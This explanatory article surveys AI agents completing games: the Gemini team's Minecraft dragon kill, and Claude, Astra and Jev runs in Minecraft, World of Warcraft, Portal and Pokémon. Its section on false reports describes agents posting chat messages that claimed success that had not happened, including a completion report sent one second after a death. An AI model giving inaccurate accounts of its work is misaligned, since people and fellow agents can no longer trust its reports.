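The agents may have known about the crystals all along but seen no way to reach them. Players lose their tools when they die, and auratian showed, among other things, that they didn't need a pickaxe. However, stacking dirt to climb is one of the first tricks Minecraft players learn. This explanation also fits poorly with the chat, in which auratian presented the healing itself as a discovery.

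The interface may have hidden the connection between the crystals and the dragon's healing. A human player sees a beam of light running from a crystal to the dragon while it heals, but the agents received only the text their own programs printed. A program that printed the dragon's position, phase and health would show the health going up but not why.

The agents may also have been preoccupied with what was killing them. The rules they wrote were mostly about surviving near the dragon. A shared memory can reinforce this focus, because an agent that has just compacted its context starts again from notes that are mostly about the same problem.

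Faldor and colleagues recorded every program and its output, so they could check when a program first listed the crystals and whether any agent had compared them with the dragon's health. The safest conclusion from the published evidence is that a model can learn a fact in training and still fail to use it for hours when it matters. The agents eventually made the right diagnosis without human help and then worked around their lack of equipment. How much credit they deserve depends on how serious a seven-hour delay would be in another setting.

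### Programs, tools and false reports

The four players wrote 2,783 programs before the win, totaling 63,313 lines of code, or about 23 lines per program. Each player wrote between 646 and 735 programs. Half of the programs ran for less than 33.5 seconds.

About 22% of the programs (roughly 610) ended in an error. This rate is hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because an agent can often learn exactly what to fix from an error message, as Voyager did, and a program can finish without an error but achieve nothing.

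The agents kept 146 pieces of code and data in memory between programs, including 42 helper functions. Some functions counted items or walked for a set time, and one ran in the background to keep a player afloat in water. The harness could leave a program's code running after its time limit, and that code might interfere with the next program. The agents' most widely used tool was a counter that made this leftover code stop itself. It was referenced in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total.

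Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the other agents about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, and all four agents used it. The agents decided for themselves what to keep and share, whereas Voyager's software stored programs automatically.

The records also contain false reports. One of auratian's programs announced in the chat that a step had succeeded when it hadn't. Two minutes later auratian corrected it, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had sent the message without checking whether the step had worked. In another case, janesick burned to death and one second later reported that it was coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

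In both cases an agent quickly noticed the error, which was the purpose of the instruction to verify results. But these are only two examples, and Faldor and colleagues don't estimate how many false reports went uncorrected.

### 605 deaths

Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) gives the main causes of the 605 deaths:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Monsters other than the dragon | 351 |
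| The dragon | 69 |
| Drowning | 67 |
| Falling into the void | 57 |
| Lava | 47 |
| Other causes | 14 |

On average, each player died about once every 11 minutes. Some of the void deaths were deliberate, so the number of accidental deaths is somewhat lower than the total. But ordinary monsters caused well over half of the deaths, even on Easy difficulty, which fits the poor Nether combat results in *EviCraft*.

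Faldor and colleagues compare the agents' 27 hours with a median of 45 hours for human players, but four agents playing for 27 hours add up to about 110 player-hours. The human median also doesn't measure how fast people can win, since many players build and explore for pleasure along the way.

### A model call every 16 seconds

The agents' weakness in fights probably has a lot to do with speed. The four players made roughly 24,000 model calls in 27 hours and 14 minutes, which is 98,040 seconds. That makes about 6,000 calls per player:

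98,040 seconds ÷ 6,000 calls ≈ 16 seconds per call

janesick's eye-throwing program, by contrast, read the game every 50 milliseconds, the interval at which Minecraft updates its world. At that rate, a program can take more than 320 readings between one model call and the next. A monster can easily kill a player in the same time.

Anything that had to happen within a few seconds therefore had to be in code that was already running. The model wrote this code in advance and read the results afterwards. janesick's report about the blaze powder, which appeared one second after a death, was probably a line janesick had already written into the program rather than the model's response to the situation.

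The agents had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, they were reading results, thinking and writing the next program while the game continued. They made almost nine model calls for every program, so most calls didn't start anything new in the game. The agents also read notes and edited files.

### What the run cost

The four players processed about 1.35 billion input tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and generated about 16 million. The input is so large because an agent's record goes back into the model at every call, and each call averaged about 56,000 input tokens. The harness could reuse 91% of the input from a cache, and providers charge less for cached input.

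At the public price, this comes to about $520 up to the dragon's death. That is an introductory price, which Tom's Hardware reports will run until 30 November. The same tokens would cost about $1,040 at the standard rate. Some reports give a higher figure, such as the final cost of $810 in Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. This covers the whole session, including the Observer and a day of further activity after the win, and would be $1,620 at the standard rate. These amounts are all estimates from list prices and don't show what it cost Google to run the model.

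### In what sense it was a first

Killing the dragon was already a goal for AI researchers. MineDojo, a 2022 research platform for Minecraft agents, listed it among its moonshots. In a Scientific American article about the Dreamer agent, Jeff Clune, who had worked on Video PreTraining, called it an even bigger target than the diamond.

Faldor and colleagues describe their run as, to their knowledge, the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents" using only the standard Mineflayer library, with no seed scouted in advance and no other game-specific tools written by people. Without these conditions the claim would be wrong, because, as the paper notes, two independent projects had already reported killing the dragon, one on a known seed and the other with 37 ready-made tools.

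The qualifiers are less clear-cut than they sound, because the agents also had Mineflayer's own functions for crafting and fighting, as well as the pathfinding plugin, which people wrote for Minecraft. They therefore differed only in degree from an agent with 37 tools, which played on Normal difficulty.

Even so, nobody had written code for the Gemini team specifying the order of the steps, how to collect pearls or how to fight the dragon. The agents had to supply all of that themselves, and this narrower claim is what matters for practical agency.

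### Whether the agents looked anything up

The agents had web search, so they could have found such methods online. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs made a network request or referred to a web source. They found no mention of a web source in the chat or the Observer's report.

This doesn't fully answer the question, because the programs ran inside the game, while web search was a separate tool on each agent's own machine. An agent could have searched for advice without leaving any trace in its programs or messages. The search tool's logs would show whether any agent did, but the paper doesn't report on them.

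The slow progress in the End is some evidence that the agents did not use the web heavily, because almost any guide to the dragon fight mentions the crystals. But auratian could still have looked the answer up in the end. Whether the agents used the web matters little for much of the run, because the model already knew so much about the game. It matters more for the crystal episode, which is interesting because of how an agent got from a puzzling failure to the correct cause.

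### One success in one attempt

Faldor and colleagues state that this was a single run, the first they launched. The result is therefore not the best of many attempts, but one run is very little evidence of how often the set-up would succeed, as Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) also points out.

With one win in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval for the set-up's win rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%. The interval excludes rates that would have given the observed win less than a 2.5% chance, and for a single attempt that chance is the win rate itself. It excludes no high rates, because a set-up that always wins would have produced the same result.

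The success rate would also depend on how much time the agents get. A one-hour limit, as in *EviCraft*, would have ended this run before the team reached the Nether, and a 24-hour limit would have ended it with the dragon still alive. With free respawns and no deadline, a team that keeps trying can have a high chance of winning eventually, even if each attempt at the dragon has a low chance of success.

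The run gives better evidence about the smaller steps. The team recovered from hundreds of deaths and errors, which is hard to explain by one stroke of luck. But the recoveries are not independent trials, because they all happened in one world with one group of agents who shared the same notes. Server trouble also forced six restarts, each from a save up to five minutes old. These add a little noise because they may have undone losses as well as progress.

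A single run also can't show which parts of the set-up mattered. Faldor and colleagues didn't test one agent alone, a team without shared memory or a team with a different model. Voyager was tested without its skill library, but no similar test exists for the Gemini team's chat or notes.

The limits they list also include the hidden information and route planning that the interface provided, and the model's prior knowledge of the game. They say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

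No one appears to have published an independent repeat of the run in the weeks after it was published, and press coverage mostly repeated the limits stated in the original publication. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes the closest comparison, an experiment by the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs. The experiment gave 50 agents, apparently all running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the survivors dropped many of their ambitious plans. Four agents then spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

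The model, team size and time limit all differed, so this was not a replication. The goal was also much vaguer than killing a dragon, and agents cannot easily tell whether a civilisation is thriving. But it suggests that sharing a world and a chat is not enough to make language-model agents divide labour as quickly as they did in the Gemini run.

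## Independent developers' runs in Minecraft, World of Warcraft and Portal

Independent developers ran the agents in both of the earlier dragon kills, and gave them more help than Google DeepMind gave the Gemini team. In September and October 2026, two other developers had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, play World of Warcraft and Portal. Most details of the four runs come from the developers' posts, code and recordings, and from press reports about them.

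Each developer made the game easier in a different way. One wrote tools for the agent, another chose its route, a third gave it access to the server's data files, and the fourth paused the game whenever the model was generating a response.

### A Claude agent with 37 tools

A developer known as AI Bengineering used a single agent to kill the dragon on Normal difficulty. The agent ran mostly on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 and played through tool calls, in which the model names a tool and fills in its settings, such as a block type and a number.

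Tom's Hardware reports that the agent made 388 tool calls in 3 hours and 56 minutes and died once. It received "no human input after the prompt". The run would have cost about $93 at public prices.

How much the agent decided for itself depends on what the 37 tools did, but Tom's Hardware reports only how many there were. A tool that mines a stated number of blocks leaves the model to decide what to mine, how much and when. A tool that locates the stronghold would replace the program that janesick had to write in the Gemini run.

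Most of the tools were probably similar to the commands that White and colleagues gave their agents, such as one that collects a stated number of blocks. The agent made 388 calls, or about 30 for each of the 13 steps into which Google DeepMind's paper divides the route to the dragon. If each tool had completed a whole step, the agent would have needed far fewer calls, unless most of them failed. If each tool had made only a single movement, 388 calls would have gathered only about six logs, because each log takes about 60 attack actions.

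With tools like these, the model still has to decide the order of the route, how much food and armour to take into the Nether, whether to retreat when the player is hurt, and what to do when a tool returns an error. It doesn't have to write code for searching, walking or fighting.

In this run, one Claude agent needed about 4 hours of play on a harder setting, while the Gemini agents needed about 110 player-hours and died 605 times. These figures aren't directly comparable, because AI Bengineering started the clock only after the tools existed. A person who writes a fighting tool can test it and add a rule for retreating before the run begins. The Gemini agents had to do that work during the run, and many of their deaths were part of the testing.

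The NetHack experiment by Cupiał and colleagues showed that ready-made tools can make a very large difference. But the two Minecraft runs also differed in model, team size and world, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the tools. Tom's Hardware doesn't report whether the world was random or how many attempts AI Bengineering made.

The Claude run cost less overall than the Gemini team's because it was much shorter. It cost more per hour, at about $24 per hour of play compared with about $5 per player-hour for the Gemini team at its introductory price.

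### Astra plans while Jev acts

On 20 September, the engineer Ronak Malde published a much faster run. According to ASCII.jp (2026), his agent started with an empty inventory in Minecraft Java Edition 1.16.5, travelled through the Nether to the End and killed the dragon after 8 minutes and 43 seconds.

Malde combined GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model TypeSafe AI had released five days earlier. Jev takes a description of a situation and returns a choice or a score instead of text, for example which of three actions to take or whether something is dangerous. ASCII.jp compares it to a very fast "if" statement that understands the meaning of words.

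Astra set the current objective and the next destination. Jev received this objective along with the player's position, inventory and surroundings, and chose an action such as moving, digging, crafting or attacking. Mineflayer then carried out the action. In ASCII.jp's example, Astra sets the objective of collecting equipment and heading for the End, Jev chooses to open a nearby chest, and Mineflayer walks the player to it. Many robots similarly divide the work between a planner and a low-level controller.

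In a simpler agent, the player stands still while the model thinks. The Gemini agents had a program running only about 40% of the time for this reason. Malde's software sent requests to Astra in the background, and Jev kept choosing actions for the existing objective until the new one arrived. A simplified program of this kind might look like this:

```js
let goal = await askPlanner(readGame())
let waiting = false
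while (!dragonDead()) {
  if (!waiting) {
    waiting = true
    askPlanner(readGame()).then(g => { goal = g; waiting = false })
  }
  const action = await askSelector(readGame(), goal)
  await perform(action)
}
```

The word "await" makes a program wait for an answer. Inside the loop, the program waits for the fast model and for the action to finish, but not for the planner. When the planner's answer arrives, the program replaces the goal, and the next action follows the new goal.

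The run lasted 523 seconds and used 35 calls to Astra and 131 to Jev, an average of one every 15 seconds and one every 4 seconds, respectively. If each Astra call took ten seconds and the player had stood still during all 35, the run would have taken almost six minutes longer. If Astra had also made Jev's 131 choices at that speed, the run would have taken another 22 minutes.

Malde wrote that "this type of movement is only possible with Jev's near instant decisionmaking". The averages only partly support this, because a model that took a second per choice would have added only about two minutes to the run. Jev may have had to make many choices in quick succession at times, such as during the dragon fight, but for most of the run Mineflayer must have handled several seconds of movement at a time.

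A plan made in the background may be out of date by the time it arrives. A player who was healthy when the planner received its request may be close to death ten seconds later. Malde's set-up largely avoided this problem because he played on Peaceful, where players face few threats and recover health quickly. He had also chosen the seed and route in advance, and the agent used known coordinates.

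The Peaceful setting may have removed a stage of the game. Blazes don't appear on Peaceful, so players can't get the blaze rods needed to make Eyes of Ender. ASCII.jp doesn't explain how the agent opened the End portal without crafting the eyes. Most likely, the chosen world had a portal that was already complete. When Minecraft generates a portal, each of the twelve sockets has a one-in-ten chance of holding an eye. A full portal is extremely rare, but players have found and shared seeds that contain one. If Malde used such a seed, his agent skipped the stage that took the Gemini team nine hours.

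The agent killed the dragon with beds, which explode when a player tries to sleep in the End. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible, commonly use this trick. The human record in a known world is 1 minute and 29 seconds, so the agent's time of 8 minutes and 43 seconds is not especially fast for a route chosen in advance.

Malde's time is closer to the best players' times in random worlds, but those players face dangers that his agent did not. Spilled.gg's *Minecraft speedrunner Skycrab loses world record after Enderman kills him* reports that Skycrab killed the dragon after 5 minutes and 59 seconds. Speedrunning rules also require the player to enter the exit portal, and an Enderman killed him before he could. There would have been no Enderman on Peaceful difficulty, and Malde's time ends when the dragon dies.

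Astra cost 96 cents for the run and Jev about one cent. The run shows that a slow, expensive model doesn't have to make every small choice. Many tasks outside games also consist of a few difficult decisions and many routine ones, so the design may well be more useful than the record. Malde says he has published the code, which would allow others to test it in less favourable worlds.

### World of Warcraft without a screen

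World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game in which players gain levels and equipment by completing quests, such as killing a number of creatures or fetching an object. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* describes a run through the Valley of Trials, the area where new Orc characters start. According to the developer, GPT-6 Astra completed every quest there in 40 minutes without dying, then finished in the nearby Sen'jin Village.

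The agent ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and received a single prompt. It played on a private server running AzerothCore, an open-source program that reproduces the server for an older version of World of Warcraft. The developer had written agent-wow, a client that connects to such a server but has no built-in functions for moving or fighting. The client offers only a way to add modules, so the agent had to build whatever it needed to play.

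A normal game client turns the server's messages into pictures. Each message is a string of bytes that includes a code for its type, which determines the layout of the other bytes. The server might send one type of message when a creature appears, containing the creature's identity, position and health. A program written to read this layout can extract these values without drawing anything.

The agent wrote a module that recognised 28 types of message and stored their contents in memory. A Python script repeatedly read this memory to track what was happening, and acted by sending messages back to the server. The developer had expected the agent to work at a higher level, but found that it was "more than capable of working at the protocol layer".

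This required more programming than the Gemini agents had to do, since Mineflayer decoded the server's messages for them. The agent may have learned the message layouts from AzerothCore's source code rather than by experiment. The project's instructions list that code among the available resources, and it shows how the server reads and writes its messages, but the developer doesn't say whether the agent used it during this run.

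The agent took its quest information from AzerothCore's SQL files, which hold the server's data, including who gives each quest, where to hand it in and where creatures appear. The developer compares this to a player researching quests on Wowhead, a website about the game. Tom's Hardware points out that the files are arguably better than a fan site, because the server itself runs on them. The agent therefore had little need to explore, since it could look up distant locations before moving. Even a Minecraft agent that can detect buried ore has to come within range of it first.

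The agent wrote a helper program in C++ that used AzerothCore's navigation meshes to plan walking routes. A navigation mesh divides the ground a character can walk on into connected polygons. Detour, an existing library, searches for a chain of neighbouring polygons between two points and turns it into a route. The helper returned the route as a list of coordinates, or an error if no complete path existed. People had made the meshes and the search method, but the agent recognised that it could use them and wrote the code to connect them.

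The developer called the agent's pathfinding "optimal" and noted that it could "exploit map bugs". In some places the map's collision data, which determines what a character can't pass through, seems to have had gaps, and the agent went through them. This is efficient in a game, but it shows how closely the agent's success depended on the game's data; a robot can't pass through a real wall that is missing from its map.

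The agent also planned ahead in ways that did not depend on programming. It completed quests in the order they unlocked each other. Before entering the last cave, it sold unneeded items, put on better equipment, learned new abilities, and accepted both of the cave's quests so that it could complete them in one visit. These plans were sensible, though the agent made them with nearly complete information about what lay ahead.

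The game's designers made this area for beginners, which makes the lack of deaths less impressive. Because the agent never died, the run also provides little evidence that it can recover from mistakes. The agent may have fixed many errors while writing its programs, but Tom's Hardware doesn't describe that work or say whether the 40 minutes include it.

The developer next wants to see whether one agent can reach level 80 on its own and whether several can work together. Eventually, the developer hopes to fill a server with agents that attempt Icecrown Citadel, a difficult dungeon for large groups, on its heroic setting. Reading the quest files in advance would help much less there, because the agents would have to coordinate and react within seconds.

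### Portal, paused between moves

Portal is a 2007 puzzle game by Valve in which the player uses a device to create two linked openings on certain surfaces. Whatever enters one opening comes out of the other at the same speed. A player can cross a gap by placing one opening on the floor and the other on a wall, then jumping into the first from a height and flying out of the second.

A developer called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play all of Portal on its own, according to *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026). The run started at 5 p.m. San Francisco time on 4 September and reached the end credits 23 hours and 43 minutes later.

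CozyBlaze connected Codex to the game through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to software, and a modified program called SourcePauseTool. Each round worked as follows:

1. The game stopped, and the model received a screenshot, the character's coordinates and the direction of the camera.
2. The model wrote a series of actions, such as how far to turn, how long to hold a direction key and when to jump or fire a portal.
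3. The game ran while the software carried out these actions, usually for a few seconds.
4. The game stopped again, and the model received a new screenshot showing the result.

The model received exact position data as well as screenshots, so it was not playing from the screen alone. The position data made it much easier to work out how far the character had moved. But the model still had to use screenshots only 360 pixels high to find the exit, identify which walls could hold a portal and work out what a button did. This is the only one of these four runs in which the agent had to understand images.

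Earlier models were poor at this kind of task. Gemini Pro completed 7% of much shorter tasks in other games when the SIMA team tested it without gameplay training. The comparison is loose because the SIMA agents had no coordinates and the games did not pause for them. Still, finishing Portal using screenshots suggests that general-purpose models have become considerably better at turning what they see into movements.

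Pausing Portal while Astra was thinking made a large difference, because turrets, moving platforms and even the countdown in the final fight stopped too. In Minecraft, a monster could kill a Gemini agent while the model was thinking. With the pauses removed, the Portal recording lasts about two hours, so the game was moving for only about 8% of the run. Each of the 3,336 tool calls took 26 seconds on average, including about two seconds of play.

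Some timing problems remained despite the pauses. Once the model had submitted a plan of actions, it received no new image until they had all finished. It therefore had to predict where a jump or fall would take the character, and a small error could spoil every action that followed. Short plans reduced this risk because the model could check the character's position more often. A plan could contain up to 1,000 steps and cover about 99 seconds, though most were evidently much shorter.

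Rocky reports that CozyBlaze gave the model no walkthrough or hints and disabled web search, the browser and the general command shell, so the agent could not look up a solution during the run. The published evidence does not rule this out for the Gemini team. CozyBlaze gave only one extra instruction, after the ending, telling the model to let the credits play.

Astra may still have remembered solutions from its training. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* calls Portal an unfamiliar 3D environment, but the model was probably familiar with it, since the game is popular and people have been explaining it online for 19 years. A written walkthrough doesn't contain the exact turns and key presses, so the model had to work those out itself. But it may have known where to put the portals, which is usually what a player has to figure out.

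A human player normally finishes Portal in an afternoon, according to tbreak. The site also reports that the run used Astra's updated context management system, which helps the agent retain information over a long series of decisions. The run used about 434.8 million tokens, or 130,000 per tool call, and about 98% of the tokens were cached input. The tokens would have cost $571.18 at public prices, but CozyBlaze's $200-a-month subscription covered them.

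A capacity shortage at the service interrupted the run, and after the restart the model ran in a faster mode. This was a smaller intervention than giving the agent advice, but the agent did not recover by itself.

The Portal run was less of a long-horizon task than the Minecraft runs, although it took a whole day. Most of the game consists of separate test chambers, and the player carries almost nothing from one to the next. A clumsy solution takes longer but doesn't leave the player short of food or equipment later. The run is better evidence of repeated problem-solving and correction than of planning far ahead. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, CozyBlaze cautions against treating the run as a benchmark.

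### Speed, planning and proof

| Run | Interface | Help that people supplied | Time | Cost at public prices | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Minecraft | Calls to high-level tools | 37 tools | 3 h 56 min | About $93 | Figures in the press; no independent check reported |
| Astra and Jev in Minecraft | Structured state and Mineflayer | Chosen seed and route, known coordinates, Peaceful difficulty | 8 min 43 s | About $0.97 | Developer's post; he says the code is public |
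| Astra in World of Warcraft | Server messages, through programs the agent wrote | Basic client, quest database, navigation meshes | 40 min | Not reported | Video and public client; developer's account |
| Astra in Portal | Screenshots, position and camera angle; planned inputs | Pauses for thinking, software to carry out inputs | 23 h 43 min | $571 | Video, public code and session logs |

Malde's run was by far the fastest, but it is weak evidence of planning because he had made the hardest decisions before it began. Having the coordinates in advance removes the need to decide how long to search for a fortress in one direction, how much food to carry and when to turn back, as a player in an unknown world must. A good route chosen by a person can also produce a fast time even if the model's plans add very little.

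Anyone with Malde's code could measure what Astra contributed by replacing it with a fixed list of objectives in the same world. If the agent finished about as quickly with the list, Astra's planning would have mattered little. A run in a random world on Normal difficulty would be a harder test, because the list would soon no longer suit the situation.

The Claude run is probably the best evidence of long-range planning among the four. It lasted almost four hours on Normal difficulty, and a loss at one stage could make the next one harder. This assumes the tools were as limited as they appear from the number of calls. If one of them contained a complete strategy for the dragon or the Nether, AI Bengineering deserves much of the credit. The World of Warcraft run is stronger evidence of tool-building, because the agent wrote its own tools for observing and moving.

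AI Bengineering appears to be the only source for the number of deaths, the cost and the absence of human input in the Claude run. Malde likewise appears to be the only source for his call counts and costs, although others could use his code to check whether such a run is possible. A video of the World of Warcraft run can show the quests and the lack of deaths, but not whether the developer helped the agent between recordings or how many earlier attempts failed.

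CozyBlaze's Portal run is the easiest to check, because readers can use the session logs to see what the model received and did. But CozyBlaze cleaned these logs before publishing them, so readers have to trust that nothing important is missing. The reports on the four runs also leave out how many attempts failed beforehand.

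## Language models playing Pokémon

Since February 2025, developers have streamed one model after another playing the same few Pokémon games, including weeks in which a model made no progress. With other games, developers usually announce a run after it has succeeded, so the public rarely learns about failed attempts. David Hershey of Anthropic built the first stream, Claude Plays Pokémon. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he explains that he wanted to see how Claude handles very long tasks. In Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence*, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University points out that most tests grade separate answers to separate questions, while Pokémon shows a model's progress towards one goal.

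Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves laid out on a grid, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight. To finish, the player must win eight badges from gym leaders, cross a cave called Victory Road and beat five final opponents. Many steps depend on earlier ones. For example, a small tree blocks the way to one gym until a Pokémon has learned to cut it down, and the player gets that move from a ship's captain in another city.

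Pokémon players can take as long as they want, because no opponent attacks a character who is standing still and battles pause at each turn until the player chooses a move. Slow model calls, which exposed the Gemini agents to monsters in Minecraft, do no harm here. A player who loses a battle returns to the last healing centre with less money but keeps all items and Pokémon, so a model can fail hundreds of times without losing its progress.

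### From three badges to a finished game

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported the first substantial progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in Red, while the older Claude 3.0 Sonnet had not left the house where the game starts. Joel Zhang, an engineer unaffiliated with Google, then built Gemini Plays Pokémon, and on 2 May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers this run and a second one. Zhang modified the harness as difficulties arose during the first run but did not change it during the second, which took half as long.

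The second run is better evidence of practical agency, because nobody adapted the harness to the obstacle the model was facing. However, Zhang had already fitted the harness to this game by watching the model struggle in the first run.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 also finished Red, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro later finished Crystal, a longer sequel. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* describes the Gemini run, which ended with a seven-hour battle. Claude did not finish Red until May 2026. Two essays on the forum LessWrong, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, describe its attempts in detail.

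In the table, a step is one response from the model, which can include several button presses.

| Model and game | Harness | Steps or hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Screenshots, basic memory, button and navigation commands | Tens of thousands of interactions | Three badges |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | Game data as text, map, helper models; changed during the run | 106,505 steps, 813 hours | Finished |
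| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | Final version of the same harness | 406.5 hours | Finished |
| o3, Red | Independent developer's harness | 18,184 steps | Finished |
| GPT-5, Red | Independent developer's harness | 6,470 steps | Finished |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | Fairly minimal | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Finished |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Crystal | Zhang's harness | At least twice as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro | Finished with all 16 badges and beat a hidden boss |
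| Claude Opus 4.5, Red | Screenshots with walkable tiles marked, notes | Roughly 200,000 steps | Reached Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Red | Similar | About 30,000 steps to Victory Road, then months inside it | Stuck in Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Similar, plus zoom and saved screenshots | Not comparable, since one step could hold more button presses | Finished |

GPT-5.1 took only about three times as long as a human player.

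### How the harness turns the game into text

A Game Boy game keeps exact values in memory for things such as the character's position and the layout of the area. Zhang's harness reads some of this memory and gives it to the model as text along with a screenshot. A simplified version might look like this:

```text
Location: Viridian Forest    Position: column 17, row 42
Party: Squirtle, level 9, 14 of 27 health
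Map so far (# blocked, . open, ? unexplored, P player)
# # # # ? ?
# . . . ? ?
# . # P ? ?
# . # # ? ?
```

The question marks are tiles the character has not yet explored. The harness fills them in as the character moves and includes instructions to explore, so the model gradually gets a complete map. It can then find its way through a cave by reading a grid instead of recognising rocks in a picture.

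*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the other parts of the harness. The harness keeps summaries of earlier play in the model's record. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reads the same record, criticises the play and tries to point out false statements. A third copy plans routes, and a fourth solves the Victory Road puzzles, in which the player pushes boulders onto switches.

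These helpers are the same model with specialised instructions, so Gemini found the routes itself rather than relying on a conventional search program. The route planner often found paths of up to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150. But Zhang's code had already read the map for it, which mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro could make little use of the raw screen. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model played about as well as before. Its completion of Blue therefore shows that it could pursue a long plan, but gives almost no evidence about whether it could navigate using the screen images.

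Claude's harness did less. It named the current location, marked which tiles the character could walk on, and could move the character to a tile Claude chose on the screen, but it didn't map explored areas. Claude had to get much more information from the image, and many of its failures began when it misread the image.

### Stairs, trees and key cards

In the spring of 2025, an anonymous developer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on nearly the same harness and described the results in *Research Notes*. The game begins in a bedroom with a staircase in one corner. The models usually went straight to the bed or a plant, mistook it for the staircase and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real one. They did this even though the harness had coloured blocked tiles red and walkable tiles cyan.

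Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably stopped making progress in Pokémon Red because it could not distinguish a tree it could cut from the ordinary trees it couldn't. Opus 4.5 had a similar problem months later. It circled a gym for about four days, or 8,000 steps, trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. It then left to do something else, and when it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

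Opus 4.5 had spent 9,000 of those steps at one spot in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze where arrow tiles carry the character along. The exit was to the right, but the only route began with two arrows on the left. The model visited the spot dozens of times and seemed to detect the arrows on fewer than five of those visits.

The model was stuck in an office building called Silph Co. for just over 50,000 steps. It needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless and often mistook the card for a person. It then took 112,000 steps to get through a mansion where switches open and close barriers, because it kept making mistakes in its notes about which switches controlled which barriers.

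In these episodes, Opus 4.5 never stopped pursuing the goal, but it rarely checked its assumptions and could go for weeks without questioning one that was blocking it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got into loops for another reason. It can take in more than a million tokens, but when its record grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* describes what Google called "Agent Panic", in which the model rushed to escape whenever its Pokémon were low on health or moves.

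### How a false note survives

A false belief here is a wrong statement in the model's record that keeps guiding its actions. Notes can make false beliefs very persistent. The harness in Hu (2026), *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, replaces old screenshots with a written summary every 20 turns but gives the model its notes again on every turn. Suppose the model writes that a wall has no gap, and a later screenshot shows one. If the model doesn't correct the note at once, the harness will soon remove the screenshot but keep showing the model the incorrect note.

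In one of Hu's early runs, a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It kept relying on that note for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu then added an instruction to treat notes as past guesses and test them again.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost hours at a ship because its instructions were to walk "up the gangplank". It noted that it should try pressing up near the ship, but it had to go down to board. It also recorded a house as explored without having seen the back half, and then failed for days to find the exit it needed there.

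Better memory does not solve this problem. In *Research Notes*, o3 kept track of its record better than the other two models, but it also held on to its mistakes longer. It misjudged the position of three balls in a laboratory by two tiles, placing them too far left, and searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions. It also treated something else as a healing centre for 800 actions, which cost about $100.

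A critic model can help because it reviews the record with different instructions. The developer in *Research Notes* found that the critic helped more often than it did harm, but it sometimes repeated a false statement from the main model because it was reading the same text. An independent check would have to use the screen or the game's memory.

Models can also lose accurate notes. Opus 4.6 once recorded what a Victory Road switch looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files.

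### What newer models fixed

Claude's vision improved a lot. Opus 4.5 could recognise doors, gyms and healing centres as soon as they appeared, which earlier models could not do reliably, but it still couldn't recognise the switches in Victory Road. Opus 4.6 could detect that the switch tile looked different but often classified it as decoration, so part of the problem was reasoning. Opus 4.7 identified the switches and used them to solve the puzzles, although it took nearly a day to keep pushing one boulder to the left.

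Newer models also used their notes better and got out of loops sooner. Opus 4.5 could usually repeat a journey once it had written down the route, and it noticed more often when it was repeating itself. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about a seventh of the steps Opus 4.5 needed. Opus 4.7 gave up on failing approaches quickly, which helped with individual puzzles but also led it to leave dungeons half-finished and walk back later.

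The final battles contain a good example of recovery. After narrowly losing to the last opponent, Opus 4.7 worked out what it lacked, bought healing items and items that revive fainted Pokémon, and used them in the next attempt.

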